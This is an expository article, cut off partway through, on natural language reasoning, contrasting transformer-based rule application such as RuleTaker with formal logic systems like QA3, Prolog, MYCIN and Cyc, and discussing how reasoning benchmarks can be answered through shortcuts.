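# Reasoning in natural language, and whether transformers can replace formal knowledge representations

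## Finding an answer in a text and deriving a conclusion from it

Natural language reasoning means deriving conclusions from facts and rules written in ordinary language. It differs from looking up an answer because the text does not state the conclusions. For decades, AI systems could do this only after someone had rewritten the facts and rules in a formal logic. Then Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained a neural network to apply rules written in English, which raised the question of whether formal encodings are still necessary.

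Three sentences are enough to show the difference between looking up and deriving:

> Members may borrow maps. Anyone who teaches at the school is a member. Rosa teaches at the school.

The last sentence answers "Where does Rosa teach?" A program can match "Rosa" and "teach" and copy out "at the school". Selecting a span of words from a passage in this way is called extractive question answering. No span answers "May Rosa borrow maps?" No sentence mentions both Rosa and maps, so a reader has to connect them through membership, which takes two steps.

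### The terms of a derivation

The three sentences are the premises, the statements that a derivation starts from. "Rosa teaches at the school" is a fact about one person. The other two are rules, general statements that attach a conclusion to anyone who meets a condition. With *x* standing for any person, they look like this:

teaches(*x*) → member(*x*)
member(*x*) → may-borrow-maps(*x*)

Forward chaining starts from the facts. Rosa teaches at the school, so the rule about teachers makes her a member, and the rule about members then lets her borrow maps. Backward chaining starts from the question of whether Rosa may borrow maps. It is enough to show that she is a member, and for that it is enough to show that she teaches at the school. The passage contains that fact, so the search stops.

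Both directions use the same two rules, but they differ in how much work they waste. If the passage listed forty teachers, forward chaining would conclude that all forty are members and that all forty have maps before it finished, while backward chaining would check only Rosa. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that forward chaining has much more to search through when answering a specific question, though it can also find conclusions that nobody asked for.

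The premises entail that Rosa may borrow maps, which means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. The entailment holds even if the premises are false, for example because the school closed last year. A single inference is a valid step if the premises it uses entail its conclusion. "Tom may borrow maps, and members may borrow maps, so Tom is a member" is not a valid step, even if Tom is a member, because the school might also lend maps to parents.

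Soundness and completeness are properties of whole procedures. A procedure is sound if it derives only what its premises entail, and complete if it can derive everything they entail. A program that applied one rule and then stopped would be sound but incomplete, because it would derive that Rosa is a member but not that she may borrow maps. A program that concluded that everybody may borrow maps would be right about Rosa but unsound. Forward chaining that runs until no rule yields anything new is sound, and with facts and rules as simple as these it also derives every fact they entail.

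Reasoning depth is the number of rule applications on the longest branch of the shallowest proof. "Rosa teaches at the school" has depth 0, "Rosa is a member" has depth 1 and "Rosa may borrow maps" has depth 2. A conclusion can have more than one proof. If the passage also stated "Rosa is a member", the conclusion about maps would have depth 1, although the longer proof would still be valid. Depth can also be less than the number of rules a proof uses. Suppose borrowing required a library card as well as membership, and another rule gave cards to residents of the town. If Rosa were a resident, the proof would use three rules but still have depth 2, because membership and the card are on separate branches.

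The passage does not mention Tom, so whether he may borrow maps depends on how we treat statements the premises do not prove. The closed-world assumption treats them as false, so the answer is no. The open-world assumption treats them as unknown, so the passage does not settle the question. Neither assumption is right everywhere. A train missing from the timetable presumably does not run, but a medical file with no entry on penicillin is poor evidence that the patient can take it. Clark and colleagues use the closed-world assumption, so the answer to every question in their data is either true or false.

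Under the closed-world assumption, adding "Tom teaches at the school" changes the answer from no to yes. A conclusion that the premises entail, such as the one about Rosa's maps, still follows whatever sentences are added. Yu and colleagues call inference defeasible if new knowledge can overturn it, and monotonic if it cannot.

A reader also has to choose an interpretation before chaining any inferences. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a distinction from Stenning and van Lambalgen's work on human reasoning. Reasoning *to* an interpretation fixes what the problem is and which logic governs it, while reasoning *from* an interpretation derives conclusions within it. If someone answers a flat no about Tom, we can't tell from the answer alone whether they made a mistake in the derivation or took "Members may borrow maps"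 to mean that only members may.

### How a transformer receives the passage

A transformer is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers are set by training. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes a weighted mix of information from other tokens for every token, so that the vector for "Rosa" depends on the words around it. Developers first train the network to predict missing or upcoming tokens in very large amounts of text, and may then train it further on a particular task. The passage and the question go in together as one sequence. Clark and colleagues feed in the facts and rules, then a separator, then a statement such as "Rosa may borrow maps". The network reduces the vector of a marker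 at the start of the sequence to a single number, and a number above zero counts as "true". An extractive system receives much the same sequence and scores tokens as possible beginnings and ends of the answer. A chatbot continues the sequence with its own answer, token by token. None of these designs labels the input sentences as rules or facts, and the network has no separate component for applying rules, so if it applies them, it learned to do so in training.

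### What counts as reasoning

Yu and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "reasoning" loosely. They define it as integrating several pieces of knowledge to derive a new conclusion about the real world or a hypothetical one. A conclusion is new if it differs from every premise in meaning, not just in wording. They therefore exclude Natural Questions, a well-known question-answering dataset, because the answer "can be simply matched". They also exclude entity linking, the task of deciding which known person or place a name refers to, because it connects things already known without asserting anything further.

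Newness distinguishes a derived conclusion from an answer found in the text. Entailment can't make this distinction, because every sentence entails itself. A program that copies "Rosa teaches at the school" from the text has taken a valid step but has not concluded anything new.

The definition covers more than deduction. It includes guessing the best explanation of an event, generalizing from examples, and deciding what to do, and it lets a system use knowledge that isn't in the text. It also excludes answers that a model has simply memorized. That seems fair, but it means that whether a question requires reasoning depends on the system. One model can recall from training an answer that another has to derive, which makes it difficult to test for reasoning.

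### Cases in between

Most datasets fall somewhere between copying and deriving. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which set the pattern for extractive question answering, is close to pure lookup but requires some interpretation. It has 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, each with a span of the paragraph as its answer. One asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity", from a sentence about water vapor that "falls under gravity". The reader has to take "under" as indicating a cause, not a location. Rajpurkar and colleagues labeled 192 of the questions by hand. In 64.1%, the syntax of the question differed from that of the answer sentence, 33.3% required matching synonyms, and 13.6% required combining sentences, in one example only to work out what "they" referred to.

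Multi-hop questions require the reader to combine facts from more than one text. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers two linked Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that needed both. Their standard example asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The reader must first find out that this is Thom Yorke, the "bridge entity", and then look up his date of birth. Other questions compare two things, such as whether the bands Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. The answer is usually still a span, but the reader needs two facts to find it. HotpotQA does not state any rules. Clark and colleagues point out that a system must therefore learn from examples which chains of facts are legitimate, whereas their own problems spell the rules out. A hop is also different from a rule application because, as Yu and colleagues explain, the number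 of hops is the number of texts a question draws on, not the number of inferences.

Natural language inference looks more like logic. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. But "entails" is used more loosely here, for whatever "a person would typically infer". Most people would infer from "Rosa teaches at the school" that Rosa works with children, but the premise does not guarantee it, since the school may teach adults in the evening. Yu and colleagues find different kinds of pairs under this one label. Some are paraphrases, some have a hypothesis that repeats part of a longer premise, and others depend on an unstated premise. For example, "Some men are playing a sport" follows from a description of a soccer game with several males playing, given that soccer is a sport. The researchers suspect that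 annotators sometimes disagree about a pair because they bring different background knowledge to it.

In another group of tasks, the rule is not stated. CLUTRR, a synthetic dataset by Sinha and colleagues (2019), presents family relationships from which a system has to work out regularities and then apply them to new cases. One such regularity is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Yu and colleagues describe this as inducing and then deducing. The equivalent for Rosa would be a list of ten teachers who have all borrowed maps, without a stated rule. A reader might well guess the rule, but the guess is not a valid step, because the eleventh teacher may have been turned away.

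### The format does not settle the matter

The form of a test doesn't show which of these abilities it measures. A question in a lookup format can require a derivation. If an extractive system is given the Rosa passage and asked "Who may borrow maps?", the right answer, "Rosa", is a span of the passage, but finding it properly takes the same two rule applications as before. The reverse is more common and has misled more people. A benchmark is presented as a test of reasoning but can be answered without the reasoning it is meant to test.

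HotpotQA is the classic case of a benchmark whose questions are meant to require combining two paragraphs but often don't. In its usual setting, each question comes with those two paragraphs and eight distractors. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a model, based on the early transformer BERT, that could not combine paragraphs. It read each paragraph separately alongside the question and took its answer from the most promising one. It scored 67 F1 (a measure, out of 100, of word overlap with the correct answer), while the best system on the leaderboard scored just under 70.

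For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese reserve was set up to protect. The reader is supposed to find that the animal is the bonobo, and then that the bonobo was once called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and it includes the former name, so a reader can answer without using the information about the reserve. People can do this too. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students given all ten paragraphs scored 87 F1, and another group who were missing one of the two necessary paragraphs scored 82.

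Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed both hops. In 35 the distractors were too weak, as with the bonobo. Another 26 contained redundant conditions, 8 were not multi-hop at all, and the remaining 4 had faulty answers. Yang and colleagues, who built the dataset, had put the share of multi-hop questions in their development set at 92%. Their figure also covers comparison questions, but much of the gap probably arises because the two groups were judging different things. A question that has two parts when read alone can need only one of them when the reader also has the ten paragraphs.

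Min and colleagues picked distractor paragraphs specifically to fool their one-paragraph model. Its score fell to 47 but rose to 60 after retraining on paragraphs of the same kind, so better distractors helped less than one might hope. However, the model did little better than chance on comparison questions that really needed both paragraphs. A shortcut that works for a weak model also does not prove that the stronger systems of the day used it.

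Even without a passage to read, a model can take a shortcut by relying on associations in its memory. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete sentences that join two facts, such as one that calls for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended reasoning is to find the year, 1984, and then the host country, but a model that has often met "Scarlett Johansson" near "United States" can answer by association. In an earlier dataset of this type, 85% of the questions had a subject and an answer that occurred together in a large public training corpus. The researchers built a new test set without such pairs, discarded answers that a model could guess from part of the question, and counted how often models that knew both facts combined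 them correctly without writing out the intermediate step. The rate was about a third of what a less careful test gave. GPT-4o scored 7.6%, against 92.8% when it could write out the step. Without the written step, the rate ranged from 5.7% where the linking fact was a year to 84.5% where it was a country, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of questions.

Those models are two years old, and newer ones have much less trouble finding and joining scattered facts. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that models which reason at length before answering did as well with long, noisy collections of documents as with the relevant documents alone. This is a real gain in ability, but a question that can be answered by a shortcut is still no better as a test of inference.

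Benchmarks described as testing logic have the same weakness. ReClor draws its questions from the GMAT and the LSAT, the admission tests for American business and law schools. LogiQA draws its questions from the Chinese civil service examination, and LogiQA2 is an enlarged version. Each item has a passage, a question and four options. In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 the questions twice, first in the ordinary way and then with a request to answer correctly "without performing any logical reasoning". For contrast, they used their own benchmark, DivLogicEval, which replaces the letters in formulas of propositional logic with unrelated everyday sentences, so that common sense is of little help. The strict score in the table counts an item as correct only if the model gets it right in all four rotations of the options.

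| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, told to avoid logic | Strict score, ordinary prompt | Strict score, told to avoid logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 57.3 | 59.8 | 32.1 | 35.0 |
| LogiQA2 | 51.9 | 53.2 | 15.9 | 20.7 |
| DivLogicEval | 32.2 | 28.6 | 16.4 | 15.8 |

GPT-3.5 did slightly better on both established benchmarks when it was told not to use logic, but this is weak evidence that reasoning hurts. With 1,000 test questions in ReClor and 1,470 in LogiQA2, accuracy gains of 2.5 and 1.3 points could be luck, though the rise of nearly five points in LogiQA2's strict score is harder to dismiss. Chung and colleagues concede that the instruction may not have stopped the model from reasoning. GPT-3.5 is also an old and weak model, and it scored 32% on DivLogicEval, where guessing earns 25%, so it had little logical ability to suppress. Still, the experiment gives reason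 to doubt that ReClor and LogiQA2 scores measure only logical reasoning. Jiang and Zhai cite it to argue that a single accuracy figure combines language understanding, memorization, shortcuts and reasoning.

The problem persists in stronger models, largely because of multiple-choice options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do much better than they did in free text, because they exploited information in the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes a model that never saw the question but noticed that all the options except one belonged in a kitchen. It correctly picked the odd one out, which took a kind of inference, but not the kind the question was meant to require. This strategy stopped working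 when the right answer was changed to a kitchen item, such as a gas stove.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried to remove such items from a bank of 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. These questions test knowledge of the law more than deduction, but the difficulty with the format is the same. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options without the question, in eight random orders, and removed every item that it got right five times or more. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also without the questions. Many of the options are complete legal statements, and a model that knows how statutes are worded can often recognize the real one. In one item, the right option allows children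 to perform "minor" everyday transactions, while a wrong one has "various", which is not the wording in the code. On LEXam, another set of law examinations, the same test gave scores at chance level. Its options read like "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question, so they give no clue to the answer when the question is hidden.

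## Knowledge written in formal logic, and why it was hard to write

A formal knowledge representation is a set of facts and rules in a language with exact syntax and meaning. To use one of the older AI systems, Rosa's library would have had to write its borrowing rules in such a language. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, set out the idea in 1959 in *Programs with Common Sense*, which described a program called the Advice Taker. People would improve the program "merely by making statements to it", without knowing how it worked inside. By McCarthy's definition, it would have common sense if it automatically deduced a sufficiently wide class of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew.

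### Deriving an action from stated facts

In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. Formulas such as at(car, home) place the man at his desk, the desk and the car at his home, and the home and the airport in the county. Two more formulas make the home walkable and the county drivable. Another premise makes "at" transitive, so the desk, being at home, is also in the county. One rule allows walking between two places inside a walkable area if the man is at the starting place, and a similar rule allows driving if he is at the car. The program derives that the man can get to the car by walking from the desk, and then to the airport by driving from home. It joins the two actions into a plan. The last of the 17 premises turns a plan for reaching a goal into an order to carry out its first action, so the program concludes do(go(desk, car, walking)).

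This was a design for a program McCarthy had not yet begun to write, and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel immediately attacked it. In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel objected that the conclusion could not seriously follow from the premises. A taxi might be cheaper, the man might cancel his flight, and the premises did not include the time. Bar-Hillel also asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the 17 it needed. McCarthy replied that he meant the logic to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises, and that he intended the example to help people think about the kinds of reasoning involved. He granted that practical problems would need a more complex model. McCarthy thought the hard conceptual problems already arose in the small example, while Bar-Hillel thought they lay in the enormous gap between the example and real life.

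### How a prover answers a question about Rosa

Ten years later there was a working program. Green, in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems*, described QA3, which stored knowledge as statements of first-order logic and treated each question as a theorem to prove. First-order logic has names for things, predicates for their properties and relations, connectives such as "not", "or" and "if … then", and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). In this language the passage about Rosa becomes:

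∀*x* (member(*x*) → may-borrow-maps(*x*))
∀*x* (teaches(*x*) → member(*x*))
teaches(Rosa)

QA3 first converts each statement into clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true, so "if *x* is a member, *x* may borrow maps" becomes "*x* is not a member, or *x* may borrow maps". The program then uses a single rule of inference, resolution. If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, resolution drops both and joins the rest into a new clause.

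To answer "Who may borrow maps?", the prover assumes that nobody may and looks for a contradiction. Green attached an extra "answer" term to the assumption, which records whom the contradiction is about. Written in Green's manner, with ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the proof runs:

| Step | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬may-borrow-maps(*y*) ∨ answer(*y*) | the question, negated |
| 2 | ¬member(*x*) ∨ may-borrow-maps(*x*) | rule about members |
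| 3 | ¬member(*x*) ∨ answer(*x*) | steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬teaches(*x*) ∨ member(*x*) | rule about teachers |
| 5 | ¬teaches(*x*) ∨ answer(*x*) | steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | teaches(Rosa) | fact |
| 7 | answer(Rosa) | steps 5 and 6 |

The order of the steps also partly answers Bar-Hillel's question about relevance. QA3 began with only the negated question on its active list and fetched stored clauses when they could resolve with a clause already on the list, so a fact about the swimming pool's opening hours would stay in storage.

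If the question is whether Tom may borrow maps, the prover derives "Tom does not teach" and finds nothing to contradict it. It then tries to prove that Tom may not borrow maps and fails again. QA3 would report "insufficient information", which is the open-world answer. It reported "no proof found" when a search ran out of time or space. The difference matters because resolution is complete for first-order logic, so it will find a proof if there is one, given unlimited time and memory, but the search may never end if there isn't. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide in every case whether a first-order conclusion follows.

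### Prolog and MYCIN

Prolog gave up some of this generality for speed. Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille developed the programming language in the early 1970s with ideas from Robert Kowalski. It accepts Horn rules, which have the form "if A and B and so on, then C", with a single positive conclusion. Both rules about the library have this form, but "Either Smith is at work or Jones is at work" does not. QA3 could store that statement and answer "Smith or Jones" when asked who was at work. A Prolog interpreter uses backward chaining and the closed-world assumption, so it answers no to the question about Tom.

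Prolog also tries rules in the order in which they appear and follows each one as far as it goes. Suppose the library adds a rule that anyone married to a member is a member. If Tom and Ann are married and neither teaches, a simple Prolog program will check whether Tom is a member by checking Ann, then check Ann by checking Tom, and so on until it runs out of memory. Prolog programmers have to think about order all the time, although McCarthy had listed as an advantage of declarative sentences that their meaning depends little on their order.

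Expert systems applied rules in narrow professional fields. The best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It had several hundred rules. Under a typical rule, an organism was probably *Bacteroides* if it was rod-shaped, did not take up the Gram stain and grew without oxygen. MYCIN worked backward from possible diagnoses to the facts needed to support them, and prompted the doctor for any that were missing. If the doctor asked the reason for a question, MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. In a blind evaluation published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis. They found 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for members of the Stanford faculty.

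Few of these rules were certain, so each carried a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion, and MYCIN combined the numbers with a formula its designers had devised. Its premises therefore did not strictly entail its conclusions. Because rule-based reasoning of this kind is not quite the same as logic, some claims about the reliability of logic do not apply to expert systems.

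### What the formal encoding provides

A resolution prover is sound by construction. Every step is valid, so a chain of any length is valid too, whatever the subject. Users don't have to test the prover on a new subject, such as libraries, before trusting its inferences there. As McCarthy conceded to Bar-Hillel, this guarantee covers only the steps from premises to conclusion. If the rule about teachers is out of date, the prover can derive false conclusions from it by valid steps.

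QA3 could also print the proof, along with statistics on the search. A reader who doubts that Rosa may borrow maps can check each of the seven lines above without knowing how the prover chose it.

Finally, people can correct the knowledge one rule at a time. A user of QA3 could add an axiom, delete one, or list all the axioms that contained a given predicate. If the library stops admitting substitute teachers, someone can change the second rule without changing the program. An earlier program, Bertram Raphael's SIR, used a separate subroutine for each type of question, and adding a new relation usually meant changes throughout the system. Green's group entered all of SIR's facts into QA3 as axioms in two hours at the teletype, and QA3 could then answer essentially all the questions SIR could. This is decent evidence that QA3 was general, though the problems were small and mostly came from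 other researchers' demonstrations. Memory typically had room for only a few hundred clauses during a proof, and QA3 was awkward with anything that depended on equality.

QA3's facts and questions also arrived already in logic. A person had done the reading.

### Why the knowledge was hard to write

Writing the rules for an expert system took two people. A domain expert, such as a specialist in infections, knew the subject, and a knowledge engineer interviewed the expert and wrote the rules. Birmingham and Klinker (1993), in *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*, call the demand on these two groups a central problem of building and maintaining such systems. Experts often can't explain how they reach a judgment, and they leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. William Clancey ran into this when turning MYCIN's rules into a teaching program. One rule prohibited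 giving tetracycline to children under eight but didn't include the reason, which is that the drug stains developing teeth. A student could therefore learn the prohibition but not when it might be right to break it.

Researchers called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. They called a related problem brittleness, meaning that a system that does well on the cases its builders foresaw can fail absurdly just outside them. Douglas Lenat gave the example of a program for skin diseases that, given the description of a rusty car, diagnoses measles. Clark and colleagues cite Musen and van der Lei's 1988 work for the difficulty of building formal representations. *Knowledge Engineering for Clinical Consultation Programs*, a paper from the same period that went online in 2018, treats the bottleneck and brittleness as symptoms of the difficulty of modeling a field at all. It argues that programs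 based on statistical pattern recognition have similar problems. If that is right, logical notation was only part of the problem, because someone writing the tetracycline rule in plain English could just as easily leave out the effect on teeth.

Lenat's remedy was to write down what everybody knows. The Cyc project began in 1984, and a 1986 paper by Lenat and colleagues proposed using common sense knowledge to overcome both brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Cyc's staff entered facts and rules by hand for decades, for example that people are awake when they buy things, and by 2023 Cyc contained tens of millions of assertions. The staff divided these into contexts to prevent contradictions, so that vampires can exist in a novel but not in a hospital. Companies and governments used Cyc, but it never became the general basis for AI that its founders hoped for. It is unclear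 whether the approach was wrong or there is just a very large amount of common sense to write down.

#### Exceptions

Size is not the only difficulty with common sense. Everyday rules have exceptions that nobody can list in full. Suppose the library refuses maps to members with overdue books or a suspended card. One could write:

member(*x*) ∧ ¬overdue(*x*) ∧ ¬suspended(*x*) → may-borrow-maps(*x*)

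where ∧ means "and". This version is more accurate and nearly useless. The prover must now prove that Rosa has no overdue books and no suspension, and the passage mentions neither, so an answer that was easy becomes "insufficient information". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), revised in 2024, goes back to the trip to the airport. An earthquake or a meteor could prevent it, and a sensible person ignores both. A mathematical proof, by contrast, has to cover every contingency.

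From 1980, logicians developed nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. In ordinary logic, a conclusion must hold in every situation where the premises are true, while in a nonmonotonic logic it can be enough for it to hold in a preferred subset, roughly the normal ones. Raymond Reiter's default logic adds rules such as "if *x* is a member, and nothing known rules it out, conclude that *x* may borrow maps". If Rosa is a member, we can conclude that she may borrow maps, but we have to withdraw that conclusion if someone adds that her card is suspended.

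To apply a default in these logics, a program must establish that no proof of the contrary exists, and no procedure can always do that for full first-order logic. Defaults can also conflict. In an example by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. The default is that things stay as they are unless something changes them. People conclude that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. But several of the logics of the time equally allowed a story in which the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and Fred lived, because each story breaks the default once. Researchers soon fixed this by giving earlier events priority. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, by the end of the 1980s probabilities clearly served many applications better.

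#### McDermott's change of mind

McDermott had been one of the logicists, who wanted to write common sense in logic; Reichgelt (1987) lists him with McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. He gave up the project in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) because the logicists assumed that a large part of thought is deduction, and he had come to think this was false. Someone who sees an empty soda cup and infers that a person drank from it has not deduced this, because the soda might have been spilled. People who make plans don't prove that the plans will work, either. If most inference is like this, axioms that support only deduction will capture little of it, no matter how many people write.

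The replies printed in the journal show how far the field was from agreement. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, accepted that most reasoning is not deductive. Most of the conclusions that follow from a set of beliefs are a waste of time to draw, and which ones are worth drawing depends on what the reasoner wants as well as what it believes. But Doyle disagreed with McDermott's conclusion that one could only start programming, and thought it was still worth writing down what a system should know, prefer and plan before building it. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought that McDermott did not go far enough, and compared him to a child who has every reason not to believe in Santa Claus but still hopes someone will find a flaw in those reasons.

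McCarthy maintained his position in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that the inference from the cup includes something besides deduction, but held that deduction is an essential part of it. Logic, he held, was "the only game in town", and anyone who devised another formalism that could express general common sense in a communicable form would end up "reintroducing most of logic". That was a reasonable prediction in 1986, but language models have since become a serious challenge to it, because they express a great deal of common sense in English and nobody wrote logic into them. They may have learned something equivalent to logic in training, and McCarthy might have said that they must have.

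#### From sentences to formulas

The library's rules already exist in English, and using a program to translate such text into logic is called semantic parsing. Clark and colleagues wrote in 2020 that few systems could reliably convert text of several sentences into a formal theory. The passage about Rosa shows why. A parser has to treat "members" as meaning all members, and "the school" as the same school both times. If the last sentence were "Rosa gives lessons at the school", a human reader would hardly notice the change, but a literal parser would produce gives-lessons(Rosa), which does not match teaches(*x*), and the proof would stop at step 5. Some sentences have no agreed translation. Clark and colleagues give the examples "Most birds fly" and "It often rains in Seattle in winter". Language models have since taken over much of this translation, but they make their own kinds of error.

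### Two attempts to stay closer to the text

Natural logic avoids translation by defining valid steps on the sentences themselves. Some positions in a sentence allow a term to be replaced by a more general one, and others by a more specific one. "Rosa borrowed an old map" entails "Rosa borrowed a map". The direction reverses under "no", so "No member borrowed a map" entails "No member borrowed an old map". Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning built a program on this principle in the late 2000s. It turned the premise into the hypothesis through small edits, such as deleting "old". For each edit, it predicted how the old and new words were related and used the rest of the sentence to work out how the edit affected the meaning of the whole. It then combined the results for all the edits.

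This method handles much of ordinary language without settling what "may" means or how to write "often" in symbols. But the program went from one premise to one hypothesis, and Rosa's case needs three premises. Similar substitutions can handle this case. In "All members may borrow maps", "members" can be replaced with a narrower term. People who teach at the school are a narrower group, by the second sentence of the passage, so they may borrow maps too. The program then needs a way to choose which sentence to use for the next substitution, so it must again search for a proof.

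Johan Bos and Katja Markert kept the translation into logic and tried to make up for its gaps. Their 2005 system parsed two short texts into first-order logic, added background knowledge, partly from the dictionary-like database WordNet, and used a theorem prover to check whether the first text entailed the second. On the 800 pairs of a public competition, half of them true entailments, the prover found 30 proofs. People had marked 23 of those 30 pairs as entailments, so the proofs were usually right, but they covered under 6% of the true entailments. Most of the others presumably depended on facts that nobody had supplied. Bos and Markert therefore added a less strict test. A second program built a small model of a situation in which the first text was true, then another in which both texts were true. If the second model was hardly bigger than the first, the second text probably added little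 information, and an entailment was likely. This test gave an answer for far more pairs, but without the guarantee that made a prover attractive.

### Where logic is still in use

Neural networks have replaced formal representations for reading text and largely for answering open-ended questions, but formal logic is still used elsewhere. Chip makers use solvers to show that a circuit meets its specification. Amazon's cloud service translates customers' access policies into logic to check, for instance, whether a policy lets strangers read a file. SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of medical terms, has definitions in a restricted logic so that software can work out which diseases are types of others. Database queries closely resemble first-order formulas, and mathematicians check proofs in formal languages such as Lean. The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists robot planning and systems in which several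 programs must reason about what the others know. In most of these cases, unlike the airport example, people have already fixed the vocabulary and the possible exceptions are limited. A wrong answer would also have serious consequences.

### Three jobs, and who should do them

A formal representation states knowledge, lets a program draw conclusions from it, and lets somebody else check those conclusions. These three jobs are easy to confuse because the old systems did them all in one notation. English can state the library's rules, as its notice board does. A transformer that reads the notice and correctly answers "yes" about Rosa has drawn a conclusion without a formula. But a librarian who wants to know whether that "yes" was justified still has nothing like the seven-line proof to check. Evidence that transformers can do one of these jobs is therefore not evidence that they can do the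 others, and much of the disagreement about replacing logic comes from people having different jobs in mind.

Clark and colleagues hold that knowledge can be written, and inferences drawn, in natural language. They describe their transformer as a limited "soft theorem prover", and hope that people will write and correct rules in English, "sidestepping the intricacies of formal languages". They present softness as partly a virtue, since a reader should be able to conclude from "Buildings have roofs" that a house has a roof, even if no sentence says that houses are buildings. They also admit that this softness is in tension with rigor, and leave open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". Their system still relies partly on formal logic, because a formal reasoner supplied the correct answers for training.

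In "Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI" (2023), Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus defended explicit logic, mainly because its reasoning can be checked. A language model's output is plausible but not necessarily correct, whereas an inference engine like Cyc's can show every step of a long argument and where each piece of knowledge came from. They acknowledge that a logic expressive enough for anything one can say in English makes inference far too slow, but they credit Cyc with getting around this through many specialized methods of reasoning. They still expect any trustworthy general AI to combine logic with language models.

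Some researchers on both sides think transformers and formal reasoners should divide the work. Clark and colleagues suggest that a transformer could propose likely conclusions for a formal reasoner to verify, since checking a proof is easier than finding one. A bad guess then wastes only time, provided that the premises are already in logic. Others have the model translate the text into logic and a solver draw the inferences, but a mistranslated rule can then lead to a valid proof of a wrong conclusion.

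Sun (2026) argues in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* that "symbols are interfaces" for people and need no place in a machine's own reasoning. In Sun's account, people built symbolic systems because computers were too small to hold a detailed picture of the world, so they simplified it and used explicit reasoning to make up for the lost detail. A traffic light similarly reduces an intersection to three colors for human drivers. Self-driving cars that track every vehicle could cross safely without the light, but pedestrians and city regulators would still need it. Sun argues that people will likewise need specifications, laws and safety rules in symbolic form to supervise systems that do not compute with them.

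Sun supports this claim with the thought experiment and a broad reading of history, not with measurements, and the claim fits some kinds of knowledge better than others. A traffic light summarizes facts that a car could observe directly, but the rule that members may borrow maps is true because the library adopted it. A more detailed model of the building, the maps and the people in it would still have to include the rule and apply it to Rosa. The strongest language models also write out long chains of steps before they answer, which is hard to reconcile with a declining need for explicit reasoning unless steps written in ordinary words do not count as symbolic.

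## Training transformers to apply rules written in English

Before Green's prover could derive that Rosa may borrow maps, a person had to translate the library's rules into logic. In 2020 Clark and colleagues tried to get the same kind of answer directly from the English sentences. Earlier experiments had mostly involved one rule at a time. For example, a network could learn to answer that Gertrude is afraid of wolves when told that sheep are afraid of wolves and that Gertrude is a sheep. Clark and colleagues wanted a network to chain rules together, and they used a different set of rules for each problem so that it could not memorize them. They called their models RuleTaker. These models were far smaller than current language models and needed special training for this one task, but they set the pattern for much of the later research, and their data are still in use.

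### How RuleTaker was made

A program first wrote a small theory, meaning a set of facts and rules, in formal logic. It drew names, properties and relations at random, with up to 16 facts and 9 rules per theory. A formal reasoner then used forward chaining until no rule yielded anything new, and recorded the proofs. From the results, the program chose statements to ask about. Some were conclusions the reasoner had derived, some were statements it could not derive, and some were negations of these. Finally, templates turned the logic into English, so that the formula

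is(*x*, young) ∧ is(*x*, round) → is(*x*, kind)

became "If someone is young and round then they are kind."

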